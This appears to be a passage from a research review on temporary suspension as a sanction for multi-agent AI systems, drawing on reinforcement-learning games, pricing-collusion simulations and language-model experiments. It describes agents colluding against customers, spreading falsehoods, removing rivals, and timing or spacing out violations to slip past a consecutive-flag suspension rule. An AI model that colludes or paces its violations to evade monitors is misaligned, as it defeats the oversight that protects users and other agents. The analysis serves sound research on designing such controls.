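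A suspension's effect on accuracy therefore depends on which agent the collective loses. Suppose five agents decide by majority vote and each is right 70% of the time, but three are exact copies and the other two are independent. The copies always outvote the others, so the collective is right 70% of the time. Suspending two copies, though both are innocent, raises its accuracy to 78.4%. If the collective then suspends one of the independent agents, accuracy drops back to 70%, with ties broken at random.

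Some systems are likely to suspend the wrong agent. MiniRep scores an answer partly by its agreement with the others, and an agent whose errors are independent will disagree more often than one that shares the majority's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and those that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so sometimes only a lone dissenter had the correct answer.

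### When suspending a bad agent repays the loss

If two of the nine independent agents in the earlier example always vote for the wrong answer, the panel is right only when at least five of the seven honest agents are, which happens 64.7% of the time. Suspending the two attackers raises accuracy to 87.4%, a gain of 22.7 percentage points. If all nine agents are honest, suspending two lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. When two suspects are either both attackers or both innocent, suspending them improves accuracy on average if the chance that they are attackers exceeds about 11%.

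The same 11% threshold applies to how often the two agents attack. Suppose they are certainly guilty but attack in only one round in ten and otherwise vote as well as anyone. A ten-round suspension saves 22.7 points in the round they would have corrupted and loses 2.7 in each of the other nine, so the collective ends up slightly worse off. Suspending agents that time their violations this way is worthwhile only if it deters them or if the corrupted decisions matter more than the rest.

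Judged on accuracy alone, a collective of similar models can suspend agents on weaker evidence because its members share errors. With the correlation of 0.6 that Li and Hai found between families, two constant attackers reduce the panel's accuracy from about 74% to 64%, while suspending two innocent agents reduces it by 0.3 points. Suspension therefore improves expected accuracy once the chance of guilt exceeds about 3%. However, the false flags that come with acting on weak evidence still erode deterrence.

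Agents do damage through discussion too, and silencing them there can bring a much larger gain. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) examined a meeting-scheduling task in which hostile agents kept claiming that a participant was travelling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had believed this, the researchers questioned the agent again. With the full conversation, 58% of answers were false. After they removed the messages that a scoring method identified as sustaining the belief, 2% were false, and correct answers rose from 18% to 80%. Removing the same number of random messages left 41% false, and removing only the message that seemed most necessary to the belief left 50% false.

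The experiment removed messages rather than agents. It suggests that a collective gains little by suspending only one of several agents that repeat a falsehood, or by cutting an agent's vote while leaving its earlier messages visible.

### When the other agents decide

Letting members of a collective vote on whom to punish gives them a chance to remove rivals, as some agents tried to do with false reports. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, studied such votes in a version of GovSim, a simulated fishery shared by language-model agents. Five agents propose laws as short computer programs, see a preview of each law's effects, and vote. A law can remove an agent from the fishery.

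Rehm took one law from an earlier run and had eight models vote on variants of it. The law removed any agent whose catch and savings were too small for it to survive. Only 8.3% of votes were in favor when the law took effect at once and the preview named the victim. The share was 54.7% when the ballot named nobody and removal would happen only if fish stocks later fell to a critical level. Unlike a suspension, the removal had no return date, and the victim had broken no rule.

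The two ballots differed in timing as well as in naming. A follow-up run separated them:

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal deferred | 33.0% | 55.0% |

The timing of a removal affected approval more than naming the victim did. Naming mattered mainly when the victim was the voter. For deferred removals, it cut approval from 53.8% to 15.3% in that case, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when the victim was someone else.

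If agents treat suspensions similarly, a collective that votes on each case will let many offenders off, which lowers p. A general rule adopted in advance will pass more easily, because nobody yet knows whom it will affect. But for the same reason, agents may approve a careless rule and discover its faults only when it suspends an innocent member.

In a separate experiment with a simpler law, Rehm added short notes to the ballot. Without a note, agents approved the immediate removal of a named peer on 50.0% of ballots. Telling them to put their own survival first raised this to 62.9%. Telling them that the removed agent would not survive lowered it to 39.6%. The largest fall, to 22.5%, came from a note that allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the case involved. Voters can therefore act as a check on unjust removals if they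 have explicit conditions to apply, but 22.5% approval is still high for a removal that met none of them.

### A second check

With a false-flag rate of 2% and p at 0.5, a suspension had to last ten rounds to deter agents from pursuing a prize of 3, and honest agents lost 17% of their time. If a second check upholds 90% of correct flags and only 10% of false ones, a nine-round suspension is enough, and honest agents lose less than 2% of their time. A stricter check that upholds only 60% of correct flags requires a 16-round suspension, but honest agents lose only 3% of their time. If the check upholds fewer than about a third of correct flags, no suspension is long enough to deter agents.

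This favours a longer penalty on strong evidence over a shorter one on weak evidence. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes the economist David Pearce making a similar point about cartels. Milder punishment triggered by a wider range of prices is generally less efficient, because the wider range is worse at separating good conduct from bad.

Additional checkers reduce wrongful penalties only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each uphold 10% of false flags, and a penalty requires all three to agree. Together they uphold 0.1% of false flags if their errors are independent, about 2% if the correlation is 0.6, and 10% if they are copies. Checkers may share mistakes even when each sees the original evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), attackers used true information to lead five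 agents to unsupported conclusions. Another model reviewed the original information and the agents' reasoning, and still accepted those conclusions on 57.7% to 69.5% of targets.

The number of votes required should also reflect which mistake does more harm. Li and Hai set each panel's threshold according to the relative harm of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an item. Combined with a correction for shared errors, this reduced losses by 15.7% compared with simple majority, and most of the improvement came from accounting for relative harm. If suspending an innocent agent is much worse than missing a violation, more checkers should have to agree.

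### Appeals

An appeal can strengthen deterrence if it separates the innocent from the guilty. Suppose the collective decides appeals two rounds into a ten-round suspension and frees 80% of innocent agents but only 10% of guilty ones. Honest agents then spend about 7% of their time suspended instead of 17%. The suspension also deters misconduct for slightly larger prizes, up to 3.27 instead of 3.18, because honest conduct now protects agents better against suspension. If the appeal instead frees half of each group, the suspension deters misconduct only for prizes up to 2.08.

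Appeals must therefore produce new evidence about the case. If a panel lifts penalties because it believes that hardly anyone cheats, it makes the mistake that the cartel's firms avoid by going through with a price war after weak demand.

An agent may accept blame when it is falsely accused. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks where an agent had correct work in front of it and then received a false accusation. The agent had access to records that supported the work, but not to the facts that would have refuted the accusation. The share of runs in which the agent accepted the blame ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 68.7% for the small model Qwen-3.5-9B. An appeal that relied on the agent's own account would therefore protect some models much better than others, regardless of guilt.

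In a further test with two models, Mao and colleagues told the agents not to undo verified work without new evidence that they could check independently. False confessions fell from 39% of runs to 17%. These agents were asked to fix something and did not face a loss of influence, but the result supports basing appeals on logs and saved work, and giving little weight to confessions that this evidence doesn't back up.

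### A short first penalty

Since one flag may be bad luck, a collective can suspend an agent briefly for the first flag and longer for a second. For example, a first flag might bring a two-round suspension, and another within the next 20 active rounds a ten-round suspension. If false flags occur in 2% of rounds, an honest agent then spends about 7% of its time suspended.

Patience of this kind did well in experiments with people. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes changed their intended moves. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, successful strategies did not retaliate after the first defection, and many resumed cooperation after punishing. But the subjects used a wide variety of strategies and had not fully learned how others played, so the finding may not hold against an agent that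 knows the rule and breaks it when it would lose the least by doing so.

A first flag does little to deter such an agent. With p at 0.5, losing two rounds deters only violations with prizes up to 0.93. The threat of the longer suspension adds to this, but only while the first flag stays on the record. Imposing the full ten rounds for a first serious violation would strengthen deterrence for the prizes that matter most, if the evidence in those cases is good.

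### Quarantine for faulty agents

If an agent is malfunctioning, the collective can quarantine it until its operator repairs it, as in Johnson's protocol, without recording an offence.

People cooperate more when they can tell accidents from intentions. Rand and Fudenberg ran noisy games in which players could see what their partners had meant to do. Cooperation was about as high as in games without noise, and most players responded only to the intention. A collective cannot observe an agent's intentions this way, but it can ask the operator to reproduce the fault and show that the repair removes it.

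Suppose that all false flags on honest agents come from faults that take two rounds to repair. If the collective recognises every fault, honest agents spend 4% of their time without influence, and a ten-round suspension for real violations deters violations with prizes up to 3.64. If half of the caught violators can pass as faulty, the limit drops to 2.25. The collective can make faking a fault harder by counting repeated quarantines against an agent or by setting a deadline for the repair, but both measures also penalise operators whose agents have faults that are hard to find.

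## What do reinforcement-learning agents learn from temporary exclusion?

The calculations so far assume an agent that knows the rules and can work out how much a suspension would reduce its future gains. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without this knowledge. It tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that brought the most reward, so whether a suspension deters it depends on what it experienced in training.

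Many of the experiments use Q-learning, one of the simplest methods. For each situation and each action, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the total discounted reward that will follow. After every step, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← (1−α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next situation. The last term is the agent's best estimate for that next situation, multiplied by the discount factor. The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the new experience.

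### How a learner comes to avoid a penalty

A Q-learning agent can learn about a suspension only by serving one. It has to commit violations during training, and the collective has to catch it often enough to change its estimates. Suspensions that begin only after the agent has stopped updating its estimates can limit harm but cannot change how it behaves.

The agent must also connect a later loss to an earlier act, which is slow because each update looks only one step ahead. For example, when δ is 0.95 and p is 0.5, an eight-round suspension is just long enough to deter a violation with a prize of 3. If the agent at first expects a suspended round to be worth as much as any other, its estimate of the value of being newly suspended reflects the loss of only one round after its first suspension and two after its second. Even if α is 1, so that each update completely replaces the old estimate,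 the agent has to serve eight suspensions before the estimate reflects all eight lost rounds. Until then, the violation still looks profitable to the agent. If α is 0.1, learning takes many more suspensions. A longer suspension may therefore deter more in the end but take longer to learn. Methods that credit a reward to many earlier steps at once can learn faster.

Finally, the agent has to value the future enough, which the designer of the training controls directly by setting the discount factor δ. Losing 25 rounds of influence counts as a loss of 22 rounds at δ = 0.99, but only about eight at δ = 0.9.

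Subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward at the moment of the violation avoids most of these difficulties. Idowu and colleagues also suggest a look-back window, which penalises the recent steps that led to the violation as well as the violation itself. Chica and colleagues' pricing simulations applied an immediate penalty, as a term in the Q-learning update. A suspension gives the agent no such immediate signal, because the agent keeps what it gained from the violation and only later receives less reward than it would have.

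### What the agent has to observe

An agent needs information about the prize and its own standing to time its violations. The two-prize example, with a prize of 1 in 90% of rounds and 5 in the rest, shows how much this information matters. The table shows how a simple Q-learning agent behaves under a five-round suspension after enough training.

| What the agent can see | What it learns to do |
|---|---|
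| The prize and whether it is suspended | Violate only when the prize is 5 |
| Whether it is suspended, but not the prize | Always comply |
| The prize, but not whether it is suspended | Violate whenever it can |

An agent that cannot see the prize in advance can only compare the average prize, 1.4, with an expected loss of about 2, so it complies. Hiding the prize therefore makes a five-round suspension as effective as a 15-round one. This works only if the agent cannot guess the prize from the question it has to answer.

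If an agent cannot tell whether it is suspended, its next situation looks the same whether it violated the rule or complied. It estimates the same future reward for both actions and chooses the one with the larger immediate reward, so a suspension of any length fails to deter it. An agent that remembers its recent actions and rewards may be able to work out whether it is suspended.

An agent that can see that it is suspended, but not how many rounds remain, learns one average value for all suspended rounds. It then treats a fixed term like a random one with the same average length. For the eight-round suspension, this lowers the expected loss from 3.20 to 2.81. That is too little to deter a violation with a prize of 3, so the collective would need nine rounds. An agent needs some kind of clock or agenda to learn to violate just before a quiet period or just after an old offence has expired.

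### Games in which agents can remove one another

Researchers have studied temporary removal in simple video games since 2017. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set number of steps. Hits don't change either agent's score. The agents used deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network.

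Leibo and colleagues varied both the length of the removal and the time apples took to grow back, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removals lasted longer. Longer removals made attacking more rewarding, because the attacker had the apples to itself while its rival was away.

Although patience strengthens deterrence, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) attacked more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents had no reason to attack. Agents with larger networks also attacked more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to aiming being hard to learn.

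The Gathering experiment measured what agents do when they can decide for themselves whom to remove. It did not test whether removal deters misconduct, because no agent in Gathering breaks a rule. If a collective lets its members impose suspensions, a longer T will probably make suspending a rival more attractive, even as it makes violations less attractive.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, placed 12 agents in a similar game where apples grow back faster if other apples remain nearby. If the agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there until the game restarts. One hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 of the game's 1,000 steps.

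Training went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random and left enough apples for the stock to recover. They found no use for the beam and stopped firing it. After about 900 games they harvested so efficiently that they destroyed the stock, and their harvest fell to less than half its original level. After about 1,500 games they began to remove one another, first when apples were scarce and then more generally. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

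The apple stock recovered through containment, because the beam always kept some agents out of the game and fewer were harvesting at any time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the stock before the game ended. The agents had not learned to take less for fear of being removed, and no rule directed the beam at those that took too much.

The beam also let agents monopolise the apples. In one experiment, only one of the 12 agents could fire. It learned to guard a small territory, where it kept the stock of apples healthy and collected more than the others, who generally exhausted the rest of the map. In another, all the agents could fire, but walls divided the map into regions. Where a region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. On one map, where some regions were richer than others, the other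 agents never caught up.

Perolat and colleagues then estimated how agents would fare if each chose between a policy that used the beam and one that did not. Late in training, using the beam was better for each agent whatever the others did, but average reward would have been highest if seven agents had not used it. Some ability to exclude others helped the group, but individual learning led more agents to use the beam than was best for the group.

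Later versions of these games remove agents for different lengths of time. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) removes an agent for 20 frames after two hits, and *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) removes one for 50 steps after a single hit. Comparing these games reveals little about the effect of length, because they also differ in their maps, rewards and numbers of agents.

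Some versions combine removal with a fine. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Cleanup, a game where agents must clean a river before apples can grow. A hit from the penalty beam takes 50 points from the target and removes it for 25 steps. Even an agent that would have collected an apple on each of those steps loses only 25 points by being absent, so most of the penalty is the fine. If agents in such a game learn to avoid the beam, that is only weak evidence that temporary removal alone would deter them.

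### Learning from public sanctions

In the games so far, agents attack whomever it suits them to. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) tried to make punishment follow a shared standard. Their agents punish each other with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. Another hit while the mark is visible removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. The mark fades after 50 steps without a hit.

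Every agent could see a record of all the hits in the group and of the chances to punish that other agents had passed up. Each agent used this record to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would punish a given agent in a given situation. The agent received a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval, and lost twice as much for punishing when it did not. An agent's colour showed what kind of work it had last done, so free-riders were easy to recognise.

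In two games that required agents to divide work and agree on a common goal, groups with the classifier earned more than groups without it. The number of beam hits stayed about the same in one game and rose in the other. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in how agents used the beam. Agents now had a consistent reason to avoid particular conduct, which is closer to deterrence than the removals in the earlier games were. However, the penalty combined freezing, removal and a fine, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of temporary exclusion.

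The standards that emerged were sometimes bad. In one game, agents had to settle on a colour of berry to plant, and all of them preferred red or green to blue. Some groups still settled on blue because of chance patterns early in training, and then punished agents that planted anything else.

Groups did better when agents learned from the full public record of hits than when each agent learned only from the hits it saw itself. Both kinds of group did better than those without the classifier. This is a reason for a collective to publish each suspension with the conduct that led to it, so that agents can learn from one another's penalties instead of having to serve their own.

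Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier after a certain point. When they kept training it, the group's reward rose early and then fell quickly. They could not establish why. The agents may have stopped the punished conduct, so the classifier saw no more examples of it and stopped identifying it as something the group disapproved of. Enforcement would then weaken and the conduct could return. An agent that keeps learning could similarly lose its aversion to a violation if it no longer receives the penalty. Occasional practice cases during training might prevent this.

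The fading mark also gives an agent a reason to wait 50 steps before it offends again, as in the earlier example of an offence that expires. The reported results cover rewards, hits and the choice of berries or cleaning work, but not whether marked agents behaved better than unmarked ones.

### Pricing algorithms that punish for a few rounds

The clearest evidence that learning agents can develop limited punishment on their own comes from simulated markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning algorithms compete by setting prices, with a discount factor of 0.95. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices and saw only the previous period's prices. The algorithms could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

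The algorithms nevertheless learned to charge high prices. On a scale where 0 is the profit under normal competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, their profits reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning rate and the amount of experimentation. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of trained algorithms, forced one to cut its price for one period, and then let both follow their learned strategies.

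The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, close to the competitive price of 1.47. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the discounted profit of the algorithm that made it by about 3–4% on average.

Nobody had chosen the length of this punishment, which lasted longer than the algorithms' one-period memory. This was possible because each period's prices showed how far the punishment had gone. A pair of very low prices led to a pair of slightly higher ones, and so on until prices returned to their starting point.

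Calvano and colleagues never observed permanent punishment, which they attribute to the experimentation that learning requires. Each algorithm sometimes tries a price at random, so a pair that punished every price cut forever would soon be stuck at low prices. The learned punishment resembled Abreu's stick and carrot, but it was milder and ended gradually. With three or four firms, punishments tended to be longer and harsher, although the firms colluded less successfully.

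The pricing algorithms in this experiment used temporary punishment to enforce an agreement that harmed customers. Agents in a collective could learn to do the same, for example by briefly withholding support from any member that reports a violation. However, the punishment in the experiment was a price war, in which both sides lose profit, and no algorithm lost access to the market or any voting weight.

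The experiment also gave the algorithms little opportunity to learn when to cut prices. In the main version, demand was the same in every period. In another, demand varied at random, but the algorithms had to set their prices before they knew its level, so they could not save their price cuts for the most profitable periods. Similarly, an agent that cannot see the size of a prize cannot wait for a large one. When demand varied moderately, the algorithms still reached 80% on the profit scale.

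### Strategy or incomplete learning?

High prices alone do not prove that algorithms have learned to punish. A Q-learning algorithm updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged. If it last charged a low price when its rival's price was also low, it may underestimate the gain from undercutting the rival now that the rival charges more. It would then keep its price high because of this error, even if its rival would not retaliate.

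In earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, algorithms restricted output to raise prices, and the effect was even stronger when they had no memory and ignored the future. Algorithms without memory or foresight cannot sustain a threat of punishment, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn the best strategy.

Their own results pass several tests of this kind. Algorithms without memory earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. When δ fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from about 85% to 16%. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price slightly, both then cut further before returning to high prices, which would be odd if they were just drifting back to their usual level. The algorithm that had been forced to cut lowered its price again as soon as it regained control, as though it expected the response.

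But the learning was incomplete. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, only about half of the pairs reached a Nash equilibrium, although the average algorithm could have gained only 0.2% more by switching to its best response. The pairs very rarely reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the algorithms' responses to a price cut were often slightly worse than the best available. When δ was close to zero, profits rose slightly again, which the theory of collusion cannot explain. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to a side effect of δ on the speed of learning.

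There is strong evidence that a price cut was unprofitable once training was over. The evidence is weaker on why the rival punished it, since a response formed partly by accident can deter as well as a calculated one, though it may be less dependable when conditions change. The algorithms also needed long training. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues explored, a pair took 850,000 periods on average to settle down. A collective that suspends a few agents a month could never provide that much experience, so agents would have to learn this way in simulation.

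The method of forcing a price cut would also be useful for testing suspensions. If a trained agent never breaks a rule, researchers can force it to commit one violation, then let it follow its learned policy and compare its total reward with that of an identical run without the violation. If the violation increases its total reward, the agent complies because it has not discovered this, and further training may end its compliance.

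### When punishing is expensive

Punishment can also reduce cooperation among learning agents. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. In each round, an agent that cooperated had a 20% chance of fining every defector next to it. Each fine also reduced the punisher's own payoff. The penalty had no duration, and no agent lost the right to play.

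Without punishment, about 47% of agents cooperated. When fining others took little from an agent's own payoff, larger fines steadily increased cooperation. When it took a lot, small fines nearly eliminated cooperation, because cooperators had to do the punishing and agents learned to avoid this by defecting. A collective runs the same risk if its well-behaved members have to use their own resources to check and report others.

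Cooperation changed abruptly with the size of the fine. When each fine cost the punisher 0.4, runs with fines of 0.60 to 0.62 ended with almost no cooperation, while runs with fines of 0.63 to 0.65 ended with a high level. With a fine of 1, cooperation collapsed once the cost of punishing rose high enough, and it did not return until the cost had fallen well below the level at which it collapsed. If suspensions work similarly, a collective that weakens its penalties and sees conduct deteriorate may not be able to reverse the decline by restoring the old rules.

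### Penalties for a set number of steps

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a more recent experiment, in which a system monitors groups of learning agents for breaches of a rule. When the system flags a breach, it estimates which agents were responsible and reduces their reward for the next 25 steps. If an agent keeps offending, the system installs a "patch" that overrides any of the agent's choices that would break the rule.

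In one of the two test games, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and taking too large a share counted as a violation. Alqithami tested the two measures together and separately. The table shows the violation rate in each case.

| Number of agents | Neither measure | Penalty only | Patch only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 62.7% | 62.6% |
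| 100 | 70.6% | 70.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% |

The temporary penalty had no visible effect. The whole improvement came from the patch, which is a form of containment because it blocks the act itself. These figures contradict Alqithami's conclusion that local penalties are enough to limit violations.

One possible reason for the failure is that the reduction in reward stays the same for all 25 steps, however the agent behaves. The agent can therefore learn from the penalty only by linking it to what it did before the alarm. A suspension has the same weakness. The penalty may also have been too small. Every version of the game already included a fine for each violation, and agents in the basic version still broke the rule in more than half of cases.

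The result does not show that a longer penalty would have failed too. Alqithami's design divides a fixed total penalty by the number of steps, so a longer period would only make the penalty at each step smaller. In a suspension, by contrast, each additional round adds to the loss.

A direct test would train otherwise identical agents under different exclusion lengths T, let them see the prize before they act, and record violations separately for small and large prizes. In the two-prize example, fully trained agents should make the same choices when T is 5, 10 or 14 rounds and stop violating when it is 15. Researchers would have to turn off random experimentation before measuring, because it produces violations that no penalty can deter. They should also count violations per round of full influence, to separate deterrence from containment.

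## How do language-model agents behave under temporary sanctions?

Unlike a Q-learning agent, which has to serve suspensions before it can learn to avoid them, a language-model agent can read about them in its instructions before it acts. Its training has also already shaped how it behaves. It may follow a rule because the instructions state it, because it expects a penalty, or because its training made it cooperative in general.

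Agents that comply for different reasons respond differently when the sanction changes. An agent that weighs the expected penalty should violate more often when the prize grows or the suspension gets shorter, and is the most likely to time its violations. One that obeys stated rules should behave the same whether a suspension lasts two rounds or twenty. One made cooperative by training should comply even if nobody mentions a rule or a penalty. To tell these agents apart, an experiment needs at least one group with the rule but no penalty.

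### A market with warnings, fines and suspensions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) included such a group in *Institutional AI*, where language models ran two competing firms in a simulated market. In every round, each firm decided how much to make of two products, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product fell as the firms supplied more of it. Each firm was instructed to maximise its long-run profit. It saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes for itself, but could not message its rival.

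The firms can still collude by dividing the market, with each making mostly one product and leaving the other to its rival. Some specialisation is normal when costs differ, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared each run with the competitive equilibrium for the same costs. They rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm specialised more than 2.5 times as much as in that equilibrium.

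The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the six configurations paired a model with itself, and three paired two different models. Each configuration had 15 runs under each of three conditions, which makes 90 runs per condition:

- In the ungoverned condition, the firms had no rules against collusion.
- In the second condition, a written notice prohibited collusion and market division and warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored. It had no penalties behind it.
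- In the governed condition, a program looked for signs of collusion, such as high specialisation or simultaneous changes in output, and imposed sanctions.

The sanctions escalated from warnings to fines to suspensions. A warning put the firm under review but took no money. A fine took 35%, 75% or 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspension stopped the firm from producing for a fixed term, such as five rounds.

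Firms could recover from every sanction. Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time, and a fined firm could return to good standing through clean rounds. Two clean rounds in a row also earned the firm a credit it could use to lower its fine by one level.

| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
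| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six configurations. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce it in these models, which were instructed to maximise profit. It lowered the average collusion rating from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

It is less clear that the threat of penalties caused the improvement. In the governed condition, each firm also received a notice every round with its own status, its rival's status and advice to diversify across products. The collusion rating depends largely on how little the firms diversify, so part of the improvement may come from firms following this advice. The experiment did not include a condition with the same notices but no fines, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

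The threat of penalties rarely prevented a first offence. Although the notices mentioned possible fines and suspensions, 81 of the 90 governed runs had at least one enforcement action. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come after firms received a warning or a fine.

### Many fines and few suspensions

Across the 90 governed runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so at least 78 runs had no suspension. Even if every fine was at the lowest rate, the fines together took about 149 rounds' worth of one firm's profit. Twelve suspensions of five rounds each would have taken at most 60 rounds' worth.

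A penalty can deter even if it is rarely used. In Abreu's theory, the threat alone makes everyone comply. The small number of suspensions therefore does not prove that suspension had no effect as a sanction. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare this ladder of sanctions with one that stops at fines.

The market is also an awkward place to test suspensions because it has only two firms. Suspending one gives the other a monopoly for the whole term, which is the harm that the rule against market division is meant to prevent. A 100% fine takes the offending firm's profit for the round but leaves the firm competing. In a collective that votes, the closest equivalent would be to withhold an agent's reward for taking part but still count its vote.

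### What a refused suspension could teach

The program rejected 244 possible suspensions because the firm had not shown signs of coordination for enough rounds in a row. This requirement protects innocent firms. For example, if false alarms occur independently in 5% of rounds and a suspension requires three flagged rounds in a row, an innocent firm has only about a 0.1% chance of being suspended within any ten rounds.

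But a firm that knows how many flagged rounds in a row lead to suspension can avoid it by competing before it reaches that number. If suspension takes three flagged rounds, the firm can collude for two rounds, compete for one and repeat, colluding two thirds of the time without risking suspension. If it takes five, the firm can collude 80% of the time. The firm may still have to pay fines, and one competitive round may not always clear its record, because some of the program's detectors use data from several rounds together.

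The collective can make this harder by counting flagged rounds over a longer period. If three flags in any ten rounds lead to suspension, an agent can commit at most two detected violations in any ten rounds without being suspended. But an innocent agent's chance of reaching three flags in a given ten rounds rises to about 1.2%.

The 244 refusals do not mean that the firms had discovered this trick. The notices said that "persistent coordination" might lead to suspension, but not how many rounds it took, so a firm could only have learned the number from experience. Firms that changed their output for other reasons would also have broken their streaks.

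The notices did give firms other information useful for timing. In round 5, for example, one firm learned that its review would last until round 11 and that it needed one more clean round for relief. In another example, from round 25, a GPT-5 Mini firm had a penalty rate of 100%, but its most recent penalty was in round 11. A firm that noticed this gap could conclude that it would often escape the stated penalty.

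Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rate collusion over whole runs, so their figures cannot show whether firms behaved well during a review and colluded again afterwards. Their program logged every sanction and change of status, so one could compare each firm's conduct before, during and after its reviews.

### Failures close together and far apart

Spacing out violations may also help an agent gain its fellow agents' trust. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how often agents paid to check a teammate's work. In the paper's game, four agents try to escape from a room by submitting a four-part password, and each agent knows the puzzle behind one part. An agent can spend a coin to check another agent's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random, so endless checking is also dangerous.

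Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script that made its answer wrong in certain games. Chen measured the share of the other agents' checks that went to this partner in the games where its answer was right. If agents checked all four parts equally, the share would be 25%.

| Games in which the partner failed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 12% |
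| Game 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Games 1 and 5 | 24% | 37% |
| Games 1 and 2 | 57% | 53% |
| Games 1, 2 and 3 | 45% | 59% |

Two failures in a row drew far more suspicion than two failures spread apart, even though the spread schedule included a more recent failure. With Sonnet, two spread failures had no more effect than one. The total number of checks hardly differed between the two schedules, so clustering mainly changed whom the agents checked. Chen suggests that agents remember their partner's behavior as a brief narrative, and that two failures in a row fit a narrative of unreliability better than two isolated ones.

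The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because, when the partner failed in games 1 and 5, the average includes games 2 to 4, in which the agents had seen evidence of only one failure. If those three games resembled the ones after a single failure, Opus aimed about 43% of its checks at the partner after the failure in game 5, compared with 53% after two failures in a row. The same correction barely changes Sonnet's result. Each schedule with failures had only ten runs of 11 games, and the pattern was clearest in these two Claude models.

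An agent that wanted to keep its teammates' trust could exploit this by leaving several good rounds between violations. This tactic would be less effective against a numerical score. Under the fading rule with λ = 0.9, two violations in a row lower a perfect score to 0.81, and two violations with three good rounds between them lower it to 0.83. A simple count of offences is the same in both cases. If agents decide for themselves whom to trust, the collective could give them such a count to use alongside their own memories.

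The partner in the experiment gave wrong answers to arithmetic puzzles on a fixed schedule, whatever the others did, and had nothing to gain from its errors. The other agents never saw these errors directly. They had to infer them from conflicting answers or from the death of an agent that had submitted a wrong password. Spacing out violations may conceal less if the collective announces each one.

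A good record before the failures had different effects on different models. Chen compared partners that failed in games 1 and 2 with partners that failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games. In the last three games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at the partner that had failed early and 39% at the one that had failed later. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the later failure more, with GPT-5.1's share rising from 82% to 92% and Gemini's from 21% to 43%. Some teammates may therefore check an agent less if it builds a reputation before misusing it, while others may check it more.

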